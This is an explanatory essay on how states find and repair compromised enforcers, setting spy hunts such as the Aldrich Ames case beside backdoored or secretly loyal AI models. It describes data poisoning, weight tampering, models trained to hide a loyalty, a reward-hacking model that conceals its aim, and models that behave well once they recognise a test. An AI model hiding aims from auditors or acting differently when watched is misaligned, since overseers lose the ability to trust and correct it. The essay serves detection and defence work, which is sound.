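# Purging people and restoring machines: how states recover when their enforcers have been compromised

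## What can a state do when its enforcers have been turned?

States enforce their decisions through soldiers, police and security officers, and increasingly through machines such as armed drones and surveillance systems. An enforcer is any person or machine that applies a state's coercive power. It is compromised if it secretly serves someone other than its ruler, or if someone else can steer it. Governments have long dealt with compromised people by hunting spies, screening staff and removing suspects. For compromised machines, they borrow methods from computer security, such as wiping a device, restoring an earlier version of its software, or retraining an AI model.

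Colonel Dmytro Koziura was chief of staff at the counterterrorism centre of the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU, or SBU in Ukrainian). According to the SSU, Russia's security service, the FSB, recruited him in Vienna in 2018, and he worked for it partly out of conviction and partly for money. He had a safe house in Kyiv and used a special phone, router and SIM card to send out documents containing state secrets. The FSB wanted to know, among other things, what Ukraine could see of Russian troop movements and what damage Russian missiles had done. The SSU detained him in February 2025, and a Kyiv court has since sentenced him to life in prison, as The Kyiv Independent's *Former SBU counter-terrorism chief sentenced to life in prison* reported in June 2026.

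The machine counterpart is hypothetical for now. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes an autonomous drone whose AI model an attacker has altered. The drone works normally until it recognises a particular visual marker on the battlefield, then malfunctions or fails to engage. An enemy that paints the marker on its trucks is safe from every drone running that model. Koziura could do far more, such as answer new requests and judge for himself what was worth stealing. But he could pass on only what he had access to, and he had to keep talking to his handlers, which gave the SSU something to watch, whereas the drone's attacker never needs to contact it again after altering the model.

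Armed forces already use AI to inform decisions about force. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military relies on a system called Maven for targeting decisions and other tasks in the Iran conflict. Euronews' *Inside the US’s AI plans for defence and future warfare* (2026) cites American media reports that Anthropic's chatbot Claude helped with the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader. These systems advise people, who then give the orders. If a model picks its own targets and fires, people have less chance to notice that something is wrong.

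### How people and machines come to serve someone else

People are usually turned by bribery, blackmail or belief, often in combination, as in Koziura's case. The motive affects what might undo the compromise. An officer who is blackmailed into spying has less reason to continue once his superiors know his secret, but revealing a secret doesn't remove the motive of an officer who spies from belief.

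An AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and software that runs inputs through them. During training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Developers of language models usually start with a huge general collection of text (pre-training), then continue with smaller, chosen sets to shape particular behaviour (fine-tuning). Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as instructions, so an inspector can't search the weights for a line such as "spare the marked trucks", as they could in ordinary code.

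The drone has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour during training. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance some actor's interests across many situations, with no fixed trigger. A model with one therefore behaves more like Koziura than like the drone. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, calls the actor whom a model secretly serves the principal. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model.

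Real experiments fall somewhere between the two. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned to favour one politician. When a user showed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even if that meant political violence or sabotage. It behaved like an ordinary assistant with everyone else, and audits from the outside missed the change. This is a loyalty in its aim, but it works much like a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for a full loyalty, though they expected this might soon change.

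An attacker can reach a machine enforcer in four places.

The device software is the operating system and the firmware, the low-level code that runs the hardware. An attacker who controls this software can interfere with everything the machine does, even if it has no AI model on board.

Credentials and the command channel are the passwords, cryptographic keys and radio links through which a machine takes its orders. Someone who steals the keys can command the machine without altering anything inside it. Defense One (2015) noted that a cyber flaw might ground a modern fighter, but an adversary would struggle to fly it away with a pilot in the cockpit, whereas an uncrewed vehicle could in theory be taken over. To take over a remotely piloted drone, the thief has to reproduce its controls. This is less necessary the more autonomous the vehicle is, because the thief can redirect it by changing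 its high-level orders.

An attacker can train a poisoned model elsewhere and substitute its weights file for the real one. Attackers can also alter the weights through the hardware. In October 2026, Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* carried a CNN report on the security firm Eclypsium, whose researchers remotely tampered with the weights a model was using and vastly raised the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The attack took less than a minute, but it required a foothold on the right part of the network and certain security settings to be switched off. Nvidia, whose platform the firm used, said that strong memory protections block the attack.

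Training data is the layer furthest from the battlefield. Data poisoning means planting examples so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Outsiders can plant such material on the public internet and hope that a developer collects it. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so poisoning it generally takes an insider. The easiest way to turn a machine may therefore be to recruit a person who trains it.

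### Matching the remedy to the compromise

Each layer has its own repair, and a repair aimed at the wrong layer can leave the compromise where it was.

| Layer | Remedy | What the remedy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Device software | Reimaging: wiping the device and reinstalling from a trusted copy | An installation copy the attacker never reached |
| Credentials and command channel | Revoking the old keys and issuing new ones | A clean device to hold the new keys |
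| Model weights | Rollback: replacing the model with an earlier version | A known-good version, one there is reason to believe predates the compromise |
| Training data | Retraining: further fine-tuning, or building the model again from chosen data | Data free of the poison |

For model weights, the evidence that a version is good can be quite strong. A developer can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes, and compare it with the one on record. A match shows that nobody has swapped the file since the fingerprint was recorded. The check cannot detect poison introduced during training, because the recorded fingerprint is then that of the poisoned model. Rolling back to any version trained after the poison arrived restores the problem. Retraining is the solution in principle, although further fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor.

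A compromise in one layer can also corrupt another. The Eclypsium attack changed the model in the memory of a running machine, so the stored file could presumably pass its fingerprint check while the working copy gave false answers. Reloading clean weights would help only until the attacker, still in the hardware, changed them again.

Something of this kind may have happened at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where US crews flew Predator and Reaper drones by remote control. In September 2011 the Air Force found malware on computers there. *Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet* (Shachtman, 2011) quotes a source as saying, "We keep wiping it off, and it keeps coming back." Technicians eventually erased the systems and rebuilt them from scratch, according to eWeek, citing Shachtman. The official account, Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft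 Operations* (2011), instead describes the malware as a nuisance, a common credential stealer that standard tools detected and isolated on support systems separate from the flight controls. It also says the malware was found on portable drives used to move information between systems. A wiped computer could have been reinfected by one of these drives, though neither account says that this happened. If the program was designed to steal credentials, someone had to change the passwords as well as wipe the computers.

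The remedies for compromised people are cruder than those for machines. A state can dismiss an individual officer, ideally on evidence, or purge many officials on suspicion by dismissing, arresting or killing them. It can also re-vet serving personnel and remove those who fail, or rotate officers between posts to break outside ties or prevent them from forming.

A service can also leave a known spy in place. The SSU watched Koziura around the clock, kept him away from important data and used him to feed the FSB false information before arresting him. This works only while the enemy still trusts the spy, and watching one man takes a lot of people. The nearest practice for machines is AI control, which means using a possibly compromised model under monitoring, in isolation and with narrow permissions. Its purpose, however, is to get safe work out of the model, not to deceive the attacker.

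### What counts as recovery

Four yardsticks make these remedies comparable: discovery, scope, reversal and cost in capability.

Discovery is the chance of finding out that an enforcer is compromised, without condemning sound ones. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that is compromised. When compromise is rare, most of the people or systems that even a good test flags are sound. Machines add a difficulty because they also make errors when nobody has tampered with them. In spring 2026 an American analyst's chatbot falsely reported that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components, and the US military almost boarded the ship. Scripps News mentions the episode as an example of unreliability and doesn't suggest tampering, but a planted error could look much the same from the outside.

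Scope is how far the compromise reaches, including which other enforcers and secrets are affected and when it began. Even in Koziura's case, which ended in a conviction, public accounts differ on when he became active. Ukraine's prosecutor general says he became an active agent when the full-scale invasion began in 2022. According to the SSU's statement on his arrest, he was on standby until the FSB renewed contact in December 2024. The discrepancy makes it unclear whether nearly three years of secrets were compromised.

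A remedy achieves reversal if it ends the compromise and returns a trustworthy enforcer to service. Capability loss is what the state gives up in the process, whether that is experienced officers, the use of grounded machines, or skills that an older model lacks. These losses can far exceed the original damage. Banerjee and Aarne imagine that foreign agents poison a coding model and that its developer exposes this only after nine months of use. By then nobody can tell the model's safe code from its sabotaged code, and government and industry have to rewrite nearly everything.

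Two differences between people and machines affect all four yardsticks. The first is that people vary, while copies of a machine are identical. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that when a weapon fails or is hacked, the flaw probably exists in all identical systems, whereas thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. This difference also matters for deliberate subversion. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) compares a secretly loyal AI to a human spy and adds that an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems.

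A compromise shared by many machines is worse for the state before it is discovered, but easier to deal with afterwards. Koziura's guilt is little evidence about the officer at the next desk, whereas a backdoor found in one drone's weights is present in every drone with the same weights and needs to be diagnosed only once. This contrast holds best for weights and training data. A stolen key may open only one machine, and human spies also cluster, since they recruit through people they know. A state can also make its machines more varied by procuring models from several developers, as both Forethought and Banerjee and Aarne recommend, but it then has several kinds of machine to inspect and repair.

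The other difference is that a state can restore a machine to an earlier version. The SSU can't return Koziura to what he was in 2017, so it has to replace him with another officer and hope that the new one is loyal. An air force with a known-good model can load it onto every drone it can reach. This advantage depends entirely on whether that version exists and whether anyone can show that it is clean.

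### How far the evidence goes

A limited news search found no public case of a state restoring an armed or policing fleet after someone had subverted its AI model. This is weak evidence that no such cases have happened, because armed forces publish little about them. Conclusions about armed machines therefore rest on ordinary cyber incidents and laboratory work, mostly with language models.

The nearest case involves drones but no AI model. In 2025 hackers broke into the servers of a Russian volunteer group that supplies "1001", modified firmware that makes commercial DJI drones more useful at the front. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, the group told hundreds of service centres to stop using its installation laptops, then checked the firmware from the week before the attack and found no changes. The group had earlier claimed 250,000 converted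 drones, a figure nobody can verify, and Shakirov estimated that the pause could delay 500 to 560 more each day. The fleet therefore lost capability because of a compromise that, according to the firmware's developers, never reached the drones. The Record reports the same assurance from the same source, so it has not been independently confirmed.

The record on human enforcers is much longer, but it also has gaps. It omits spies who were never caught, and much of the public information about the rest comes from the services that caught them, as with Koziura. Many purges also had little to do with enemy recruitment, because rulers often feared a coup or wanted to remove corrupt officials. These purges are good evidence of the harm done by losing experienced officers all at once, but much poorer evidence of whether a purge finds foreign agents, because a ruler who fears a coup may remove the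 officers most able to mount one, whoever they serve.

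## How is a turned officer or a compromised model discovered?

The search for Aldrich Ames is probably the most fully documented public case of a service hunting for a spy in its own ranks. Ames, a CIA officer, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia from April 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. He never commanded troops or police, so he counts as an enforcer only in the broad sense of a security officer, but a state looking for a turned policeman or general would have much the same methods to choose from. Two official reports from 1994 reconstruct the search in detail, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* and one by the CIA Inspector General.

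### Nine years to find Aldrich Ames

In 1985 Ames headed the branch that checked the CIA's Soviet operations for signs of compromise. He was going through a divorce and worried about debts. On 16 April he walked into the Soviet Embassy in Washington and left an envelope for the senior KGB officer there, in which he offered information and asked for $50,000. Two months later he handed over documents that he had carried out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags. They identified more than ten of the best Soviet sources the CIA and FBI had. His go-between was a Soviet diplomat whom the CIA let him meet because it thought he was assessing the man as a possible recruit.

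The CIA noticed fairly quickly that something was wrong. From the autumn of 1985 it learned that the Soviets were arresting one source after another, and as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations collapsed or ran into trouble in 1985 and 1986. A service with a spy in place normally avoids this, since arresting everyone he names points back to him. Ames later said his handlers regretted the arrests but thought the Soviet leadership had felt it had little choice. This Soviet mistake alerted the CIA. If the KGB had arrested the sources slowly, or left them free and fed them false information, the CIA might have had nothing to investigate for years.

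The CIA knew that there was a leak but not where it was. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee, had betrayed some of the same operations at about the same time before fleeing the country. A 1988 tally of 16 lost agents showed that Howard had certainly known about three of them and might have known about seven more, which left six whose loss his betrayal couldn't explain. Careless handling or Soviet access to the CIA's communications might have accounted for those six. Investigators spent months of 1987 on the theory that a Marine guard had let the KGB into the US Embassy in Moscow, a claim that another guard made and then withdrew.

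The KGB encouraged the confusion. It got sources who were already under arrest to make contact as if they were free, and in 1988 it sent one of its officers to tell the CIA that five of the cases had failed because of poor tradecraft. The CIA was still analysing his information two years later.

The first clue that pointed to Ames himself came from a colleague in November 1989. Ames had returned from a posting in Rome visibly richer. He told people that his wife's family in Colombia was wealthy, but the colleague knew it wasn't. The CIA had one investigator for such cases. He found that Ames, who earned less than $70,000 a year, had bought a $540,000 house with no trace of a mortgage and had made three large cash transactions. In January 1990 the investigator left for a two-month training course. Nobody took over his work, and when he came back the CIA assigned him to other leads.

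In April 1991 Ames took a polygraph test, which records reactions such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. He showed signs of deception in the first session but passed after a second. He had also passed a test in 1986. The examiners hadn't seen the results of a background investigation in which several colleagues described his spending. A CIA officer in Bogotá then reported, on very limited information, that the family of Ames's wife was financially stable and had once given away land worth millions. The investigators put the inquiry on hold that autumn.

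Investigators finally identified Ames by listing who had access to the lost cases and then comparing the dates of his bank deposits and meetings. In 1991 a joint team of two CIA and two FBI officers listed 198 CIA employees who had had access, and picked 29 for priority attention. The team conceded that its selection was more art than science, and some members suspected other people more than Ames. But only Ames, of the 29, had known unexplained wealth, so the team examined only his finances. In August 1992 it found that many of his deposits matched his meetings with the Soviet diplomat. The FBI began its own investigation in 1993, tapped his telephone and searched his rubbish, where it found a torn note about a secret meeting in Bogotá. It arrested him in February 1994 because he was about to travel to Moscow for work.

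According to the CIA Inspector General, the hunt took so long "not because he was careful and crafty, but because the Agency effort was inadequate". Managers gave it little attention and few people, and the team preferred analysing old operations to examining bank records. Part of the reluctance went back to James Angleton, the CIA counterintelligence chief whose excesses forced him out in 1974 and discredited spy-hunting inside the agency for years.

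These failings make the Ames case a poor guide to how quickly a competent service could find a spy. Ames drank heavily, bought two Jaguars in three years and left documents about his espionage on his home computer. But a more careful spy in the same post might not have been caught. Robert Hanssen, a mole in the FBI, stayed hidden until 2001.

### What usually gives a spy away

Defectors can be the quickest route to a spy, because they may know who he is. In August 1985 a KGB colonel, Vitaly Yurchenko, defected and described a former CIA employee whom the KGB called "Robert". The CIA soon worked out that this was Howard. But Yurchenko apparently knew nothing of Ames, one of the three officers the CIA chose to debrief him. From 1987 the CIA and FBI tried to recruit Soviet officers who might know how the sources had been lost, but after seven years the effort had produced little.

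Bad tips also waste time. In 1990 a defector said the KGB had recruited a CIA officer in the 1970s, and investigators pursued the lead for more than a year before judging it unreliable. In 1991 a CIA officer abroad made a similar report, which he had probably invented to advance his career or make money.

Unexplained wealth is a good clue to a spy who works for pay, but it won't reveal one who acts from belief or under blackmail. It can also cast suspicion on innocent people. In 1988 the CIA investigated another employee in Ames's division, who had often struggled with polygraph tests and was spending far more than his salary. The money came from his spouse's inheritance. Ames lied when he gave much the same explanation about his own wife. The innocent employee lost his access to sensitive operations anyway, and the inquiry occupied the CIA's only investigator for a year.

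Instead of waiting for evidence, a service can create it by planting marked information. It gives each suspect a slightly different false report, or sends a different one through each channel it distrusts, then watches which version the enemy acts on. The CIA tried something like this in late 1985, when it ran probes to find out whether the KGB was reading its communications. It saw no reaction, which could mean either that the communications were secure or that the KGB was reading them and chose not to respond.

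### Why a service cannot simply test everyone

All these methods need either luck or a lead. Screening the whole staff needs neither, but the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains why it works so badly when spies are rare. Its example uses 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that, given a randomly chosen liar and a randomly chosen truthful person, the test has a 90 percent chance of rating the liar as more deceptive. The examiner still has to decide how suspicious a chart must look before the person fails.

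| Where the examiner sets the threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Strict, to spare loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the sensitive threshold 1,606 people fail, so a person who fails has about a one in 200 chance of being a spy. The strict threshold raises this to about one in 20, but it lets eight of the ten spies through. The general formula is

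P(spy given a fail) = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)),

where b is the base rate, s is the share of spies who fail and f is the share of loyal people who fail. With b = 0.001, s = 0.8 and f = 0.16, the result is 0.005. The loyal employees swamp the spies because there are 999 times as many of them.

Raising the base rate helps more than any likely improvement in the test. Suppose exactly one of the 198 people on the Ames team's list was a spy. The same sensitive polygraph would fail about 32 loyal people, and anyone who failed would have roughly a one in 40 chance of being guilty. If the team tested only its 29 priority suspects and the spy was among them, the chance would be about one in seven. The team raised the base rate by using old access records, before it had tested anyone.

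The polygraph is even worse at screening than these figures suggest, because the council assumed a more accurate test than the evidence supports. The 57 studies it used mostly concerned mock crimes, where the examiner can ask about one specific act. Screening relies on vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed a secret, and spies may learn to control their reactions. Doctors often follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but the council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. It therefore advised against using a failed test as grounds for action over a person's job.

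Passing a polygraph test can also do harm. The council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph may lead agencies to relax their other precautions, and the investigators became less suspicious of Ames after he passed in 1991.

A better argument for screening is that it deters spying. Ames said that he might not have started spying in 1985 if he had known that a polygraph was coming the next year. But screening can also create the spies it is meant to find. Howard was unsuitable for the job but not yet a spy when he made damaging admissions during a polygraph in 1983. The CIA abruptly dismissed him, and his resentment grew until he went to the KGB.

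### Testing a model from the outside

The simplest way to examine a model is to give it inputs and study what it does. Auditors call this behavioural or black-box testing, because it doesn't involve looking at the weights. A tester could show a hundred thousand pictures of trucks to the drone that ignores vehicles bearing a painted marker, and find nothing wrong because none of the trucks carried the marker. This kind of testing is difficult because the number of possible cues is enormous and perhaps only one matters.

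*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* measured how severe this problem is, using the language models described earlier that secretly favour one politician. The experimenters fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, each on about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the assistant encouraged an extremist who wanted to help the politician. In the rest, either the extremism was missing or the politician was someone else, and the assistant refused. The contrast taught the models when to hide their loyalty.

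The training worked about equally well at every size. The models showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of new conversations that met the conditions. They showed it in at most 2.5 percent of conversations without the extreme intent, and in at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician.

The experimenters then tried to expose the loyalty with five standard techniques, which included asking the model directly and writing the opening words of a confession for it to continue. They ran each technique 30 times on each model and varied how much the auditor knew. When the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, no technique detected it in any model. The result was the same when the auditor also knew that the cue was an extremist user. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17 percent of attempts, and many others still found nothing.

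Petri, an automated auditor that uses an AI agent to invent scenarios and converse with the model under test, did no better until it received both the name and the cue, when it was only confirming a loyalty already known. Even then, it had trouble distinguishing models with the loyalty training from models without it. In 20 conversations with each model, human reviewers saw loyal-looking behaviour 40 percent of the time from the smallest trained model and 70 percent of the time from the same model without the training. Small models sometimes go along with an extremist simply because their safeguards are weak.

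False confessions caused similar trouble. When auditors press a model to reveal a hidden aim, it may make one up. An AI judge flagged 106 apparent confessions or slips, and the reviewers accepted 71. The reviewers already knew the right answer, so they could reject any confession that got the details wrong. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model couldn't do this, so the false positive rate in practice would probably be higher.

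An auditor could instead test every plausible combination of beneficiary and cue. With 100 possible beneficiaries, 100 possible cues and 20 conversations for each pair, testing one model would take 200,000 conversations and cover only the suspicions on the list. The paper regards such a brute-force search as prohibitively expensive and suggests starting with the most likely enemies. Investigators also rescued the Ames inquiry by drawing up a shortlist, though theirs named possible spies rather than possible beneficiaries.

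### Looking inside the model

An auditor who has the weights can also examine the model's internal activity, which is called white-box inspection. One tool is a probe, a simple statistical test for a telltale pattern in that activity. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* cites earlier work by Anthropic researchers in which probes detected models with planted backdoors, but notes that nobody yet knows whether probes would detect a model trained to evade them.

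Anthropic tested a wider set of tools in a 2025 exercise, which Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the automated system that graded it in training, including by exploiting that system's known errors, and to conceal this aim. They then gave the model to four teams who didn't know the hidden objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data for suspicious passages, probed the model's behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find the objective.

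This is good evidence that access matters, though only four teams took part and the exercise doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. The teams were also investigating a model that did have a hidden problem. A state checking a hundred models, of which perhaps one is compromised, would need to know how often the same methods produce convincing but false evidence against a clean model.

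*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner meant to automate the search for backdoors. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests pieces of those fragments as possible triggers. It looks for unusual patterns in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence each other. In a test with backdoors that always produced the same fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 compromised models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones.

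The scanner produced no false positives, but it was tested on only 13 clean models, so its true false positive rate could be as high as 20 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If one model in a thousand were compromised, a rate that high would put the scanner in the same position as the polygraph at its sensitive threshold. The rate could also be much lower, and testing a few hundred more clean models would show which. A secret loyalty would be harder to scan for, since it has no fixed phrase to recover or fixed response to recognise.

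### Checking what the model learned from

The third place to look is the training data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend filtering it for poisoned content and recording where each piece came from. If the records are reliable, an auditor can concentrate on material from doubtful sources, as the Ames team concentrated on people with access.

In the secret-loyalty experiments, this was more promising than questioning the finished model. The experimenters mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones so that the poisoned ones made up 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 percent of the training set. The loyalty still appeared in 61.5, 64.5 and 55.5 percent, respectively, of the conversations meant to trigger it. However, each model saw poisoned examples about the same number of times in all three runs, so the result shows that adding clean data doesn't cancel the effect of the poisoned examples, but not that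 fewer exposures to them would have been enough.

A second AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rated how worrying they were on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of those with the top rating were harmless:

| Share of training data that was poisoned | Conversations given the top rating | Of these, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
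| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The experimenters didn't report how many poisoned conversations the monitor missed. On average, a random hundred conversations would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones, so the monitor probably gave the top rating to fewer than half of those. Missing some matters less than it would in a spy hunt, because one confirmed example is enough to show that somebody has tampered with the data, whereas catching one spy leaves the others in place. A false alarm also does little harm, since somebody only has to read a harmless conversation and nobody's career suffers.

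The base-rate problem returns when the data set is very large. The monitor gave its top rating to two clean conversations in each sample, about 2 percent of the clean ones. At that rate, a million documents would produce about 20,000 false alarms. The attack with 250 poisoned documents described earlier would add at most 250 true ones, and pre-training collections are much larger than a million documents. Data auditing therefore looks more practical for fine-tuning, where the data sets are smaller and the developer usually chose them.

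These poisoned conversations were also easy to recognise, because they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. The paper cites newer techniques that use innocent-looking data to pass a trait to a model, and these could defeat such a monitor completely. The drone's poison might be thousands of mislabelled pictures of trucks with a small painted shape, and a reviewer could take those for ordinary mistakes.

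More complicated compromises seem to leave more to find. For comparison, the experimenters planted a simple backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model, triggered by a set phrase about a sunset. It worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000. But after about 1,000 examples, the model also gave the planted response to 21 percent of inputs without the trigger, and this rate fell to 1 percent only after 16,000 examples. An attacker who can slip in only a few examples may therefore have to accept a backdoor that sometimes activates in public without its trigger.

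### A backdoor that no practical test can find

All these methods could improve, but Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under some standard assumptions from cryptography, no inspector, however good, would always succeed. They considered a state that hands the training of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to a dishonest contractor. The returned model works normally, but the contractor keeps a secret key. The key lets the contractor slightly alter any input so that the model puts it in whichever category the contractor chooses.

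They defined undetectable in terms of tests. Take any test T that a computer can run in a practical amount of time (formally, in polynomial time). The backdoor is undetectable if

|P(T flags the backdoored model) − P(T flags a clean model)|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks towards zero extremely fast as the secret key gets longer. The test's detection rate is then practically the same as its false positive rate. A failed test leaves the inspector exactly as suspicious as before, whatever the base rate.

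The first theorem covers inspectors who can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which people already use to authenticate software updates. The contractor builds a hidden signature check into the model, then triggers it with an altered input that contains a valid signature. Finding a trigger by experiment would be as hard as forging a signature. The theorem applies to any classifier, but someone who examined the network itself might notice the added check.

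A second theorem covers inspectors who have the complete model and its training data. The contractor trains the model properly on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The inspector can't tell the tampered numbers from untampered ones if a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof applies to a simple type of model based on random features and doesn't extend to the large networks behind chatbots.

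The theorems rule out a general guarantee that testing will find a backdoor. Real backdoors may still be detectable, and the Microsoft scanner found most of those it was tested on. The theorems also assume that the attacker controls the training process, which someone who merely plants poisoned documents on the internet doesn't. But a state that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust can't rely on testing afterwards, however thorough, and would do better to supervise the training or do it itself.

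### How the two searches compare

*M-Trends 2025*, a report by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, puts the median time between an ordinary computer break-in and its discovery at 11 days for the cases the firm investigated in 2024. In 2011 the median was more than a year. These medians leave out intruders nobody has found, and they are shorter because extortionists announce themselves to their victims. Ames spied for almost nine years before he was caught, but his is a single case and not a typical one.

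The 11-day figure also has little bearing on compromised AI models. Network intruders connect to machines, copy files and try passwords, which gives defenders activity to look for. The same applies to attacks on a drone's device software or command channel. But a backdoor in the model's weights sends no messages and opens no files. It may do nothing until the enemy needs it, so the first visible sign could be a failure in battle.

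A state with a thousand identical drones can spend its whole inspection budget examining the model from one of them in a laboratory, then compare fingerprints of the files to confirm that the other 999 match. It would have to investigate a thousand officers individually, because clearing one doesn't clear the others.

The inspector can also question a model as often as necessary, in different words each time, without alerting it, because a model can start every session with no memory of the last one. In the Ames case, the fear of alerting him caused much of the delay. The CIA waited for his regular polygraph in 1991 so that the test would seem routine, and for the same reason its examiners asked no special questions about his money. He had expected some, and had a notarised letter ready that described his house as a gift from his mother-in-law.

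This advantage disappears if the model can recognise a test, which doesn't require much intelligence. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two cues at once, one of which, such as the name of a government agency, never comes up in the developer's own evaluations. The loyalty in the Qwen experiments depended partly on signs that the situation was real and that no researcher was probing. A drone's model might respond only to the heat, dust and camera vibration of an actual flight. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but they have to guess which details matter. A more capable model might work out for itself that it was being tested and behave well until the test was over, as a human spy does.

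People, on the other hand, give themselves away in ways that a model can't. Spies spend money, confess to their wives and fall out with their handlers. Their colleagues notice and sometimes report them, and an officer on the enemy's side may defect and name them. A spy can also change his mind and come back, bringing what he knows about the people who recruited him. But somebody had to alter a compromised model's weights or poison its data, and if that person was a bribed engineer, bank records like those that exposed Ames might lead investigators to the engineer and then to the model.

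## How does a state establish how far the compromise reaches?

A state that has found one turned officer or one altered model still knows little about the scope of the compromise. It has to work that out before choosing a remedy, by answering the three questions in the table below. If it underestimates the scope, part of the compromise survives the remedy, and if it overestimates the scope, it sidelines loyal officers or grounds sound machines.

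| Question | A turned officer | A compromised machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is affected? | People he recruited, vetted or worked with in secret | Every unit running the same version, and every system whose keys it held |
| Since when? | First contact with his handlers, or first unexplained payment | First altered version, or first unauthorised access |
| What did it touch? | Files he read, operations he knew about, reports he wrote | Systems it connected to, and everything it produced |

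### Tracing what an officer gave away

Intelligence services call the inquiry that follows a spy's exposure a damage assessment. Investigators list everything the spy could have known, then look for evidence of what he passed on and what the enemy did with it. The list is much easier to draw up if the service keeps its secrets in compartments, where only named people may see the files on a given operation. The 198 names on the Ames team's list came from records of who had such access. These records don't show what an officer overheard from indiscreet colleagues. Compartments also have a drawback, because people who can't see each other's files may miss a connection between them.

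Investigators also trace the spy's contacts, including anyone he hired, promoted or cleared. Contact with the spy is a reason to investigate someone, but it is weak evidence of guilt, because most of an officer's contacts are just colleagues. The spy's accomplices may not be among his contacts, because intelligence services try to keep their agents from knowing about one another so that one arrest doesn't lead to the next.

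A compromise extends to decisions that other people based on the compromised officer's work. The CIA's 1995 damage assessment of the Ames case found that the agency had sent senior American officials reports from sources it knew or suspected were under KGB control, often without warning them. Arresting Ames did not correct any conclusions those officials had drawn from the reports.

The spy is often the best witness to how far the compromise reaches, if he has a reason to tell the truth. Ames agreed to answer questions as part of a plea bargain that also gave his wife a shorter sentence. Investigators could check his answers against bank records and old files. They could also question him again when something new came up, which a state can't do if it executes a spy quickly.

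### Why threats make the list of suspects longer

A frightened suspect wants the questioning to stop. Denial won't stop it, even when it is true, but naming someone might. So guilty and innocent suspects both give names, and the innocent ones have to guess.

Suppose a service arrests ten officers, one of whom is a spy who knows no other agents. Under threat, each names three colleagues. The service arrests those 30 and gets 90 more names, then arrests those 90 and gets another 270. After three rounds it has 400 suspects, assuming that nobody is named twice and that none of the guesses hits another spy. The group still contains only one spy, so the proportion of suspects who are guilty has fallen from one in ten to one in 400.

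When several suspects name the same man, their agreement means very little if the interrogators suggested his name or he was already unpopular, though it may convince investigators that they are uncovering a network. A confession is useful when it contains something that the interrogator didn't know and can check, such as the location of a hidden radio. A list of names that the interrogator can test only by threatening more people doesn't meet this standard.

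### What records can show about a machine

Unlike a person, a machine can't be frightened into accusing others, and much of the evidence about its past is available only if somebody kept the files.

A version registry records which software and which model each unit was running, and when. If a laboratory finds a backdoor in one version of a drone's model, investigators can use the registry to list the drones that ran it. Access logs record who opened or changed the weights, the training data and the computers that build the software. They help to date the compromise and may identify the person responsible. A digital signature on a file shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved it and that nobody has changed it since. Records of training data show where each batch came from and which models were trained on it, so investigators who find a poisoned batch can trace every affected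 model.

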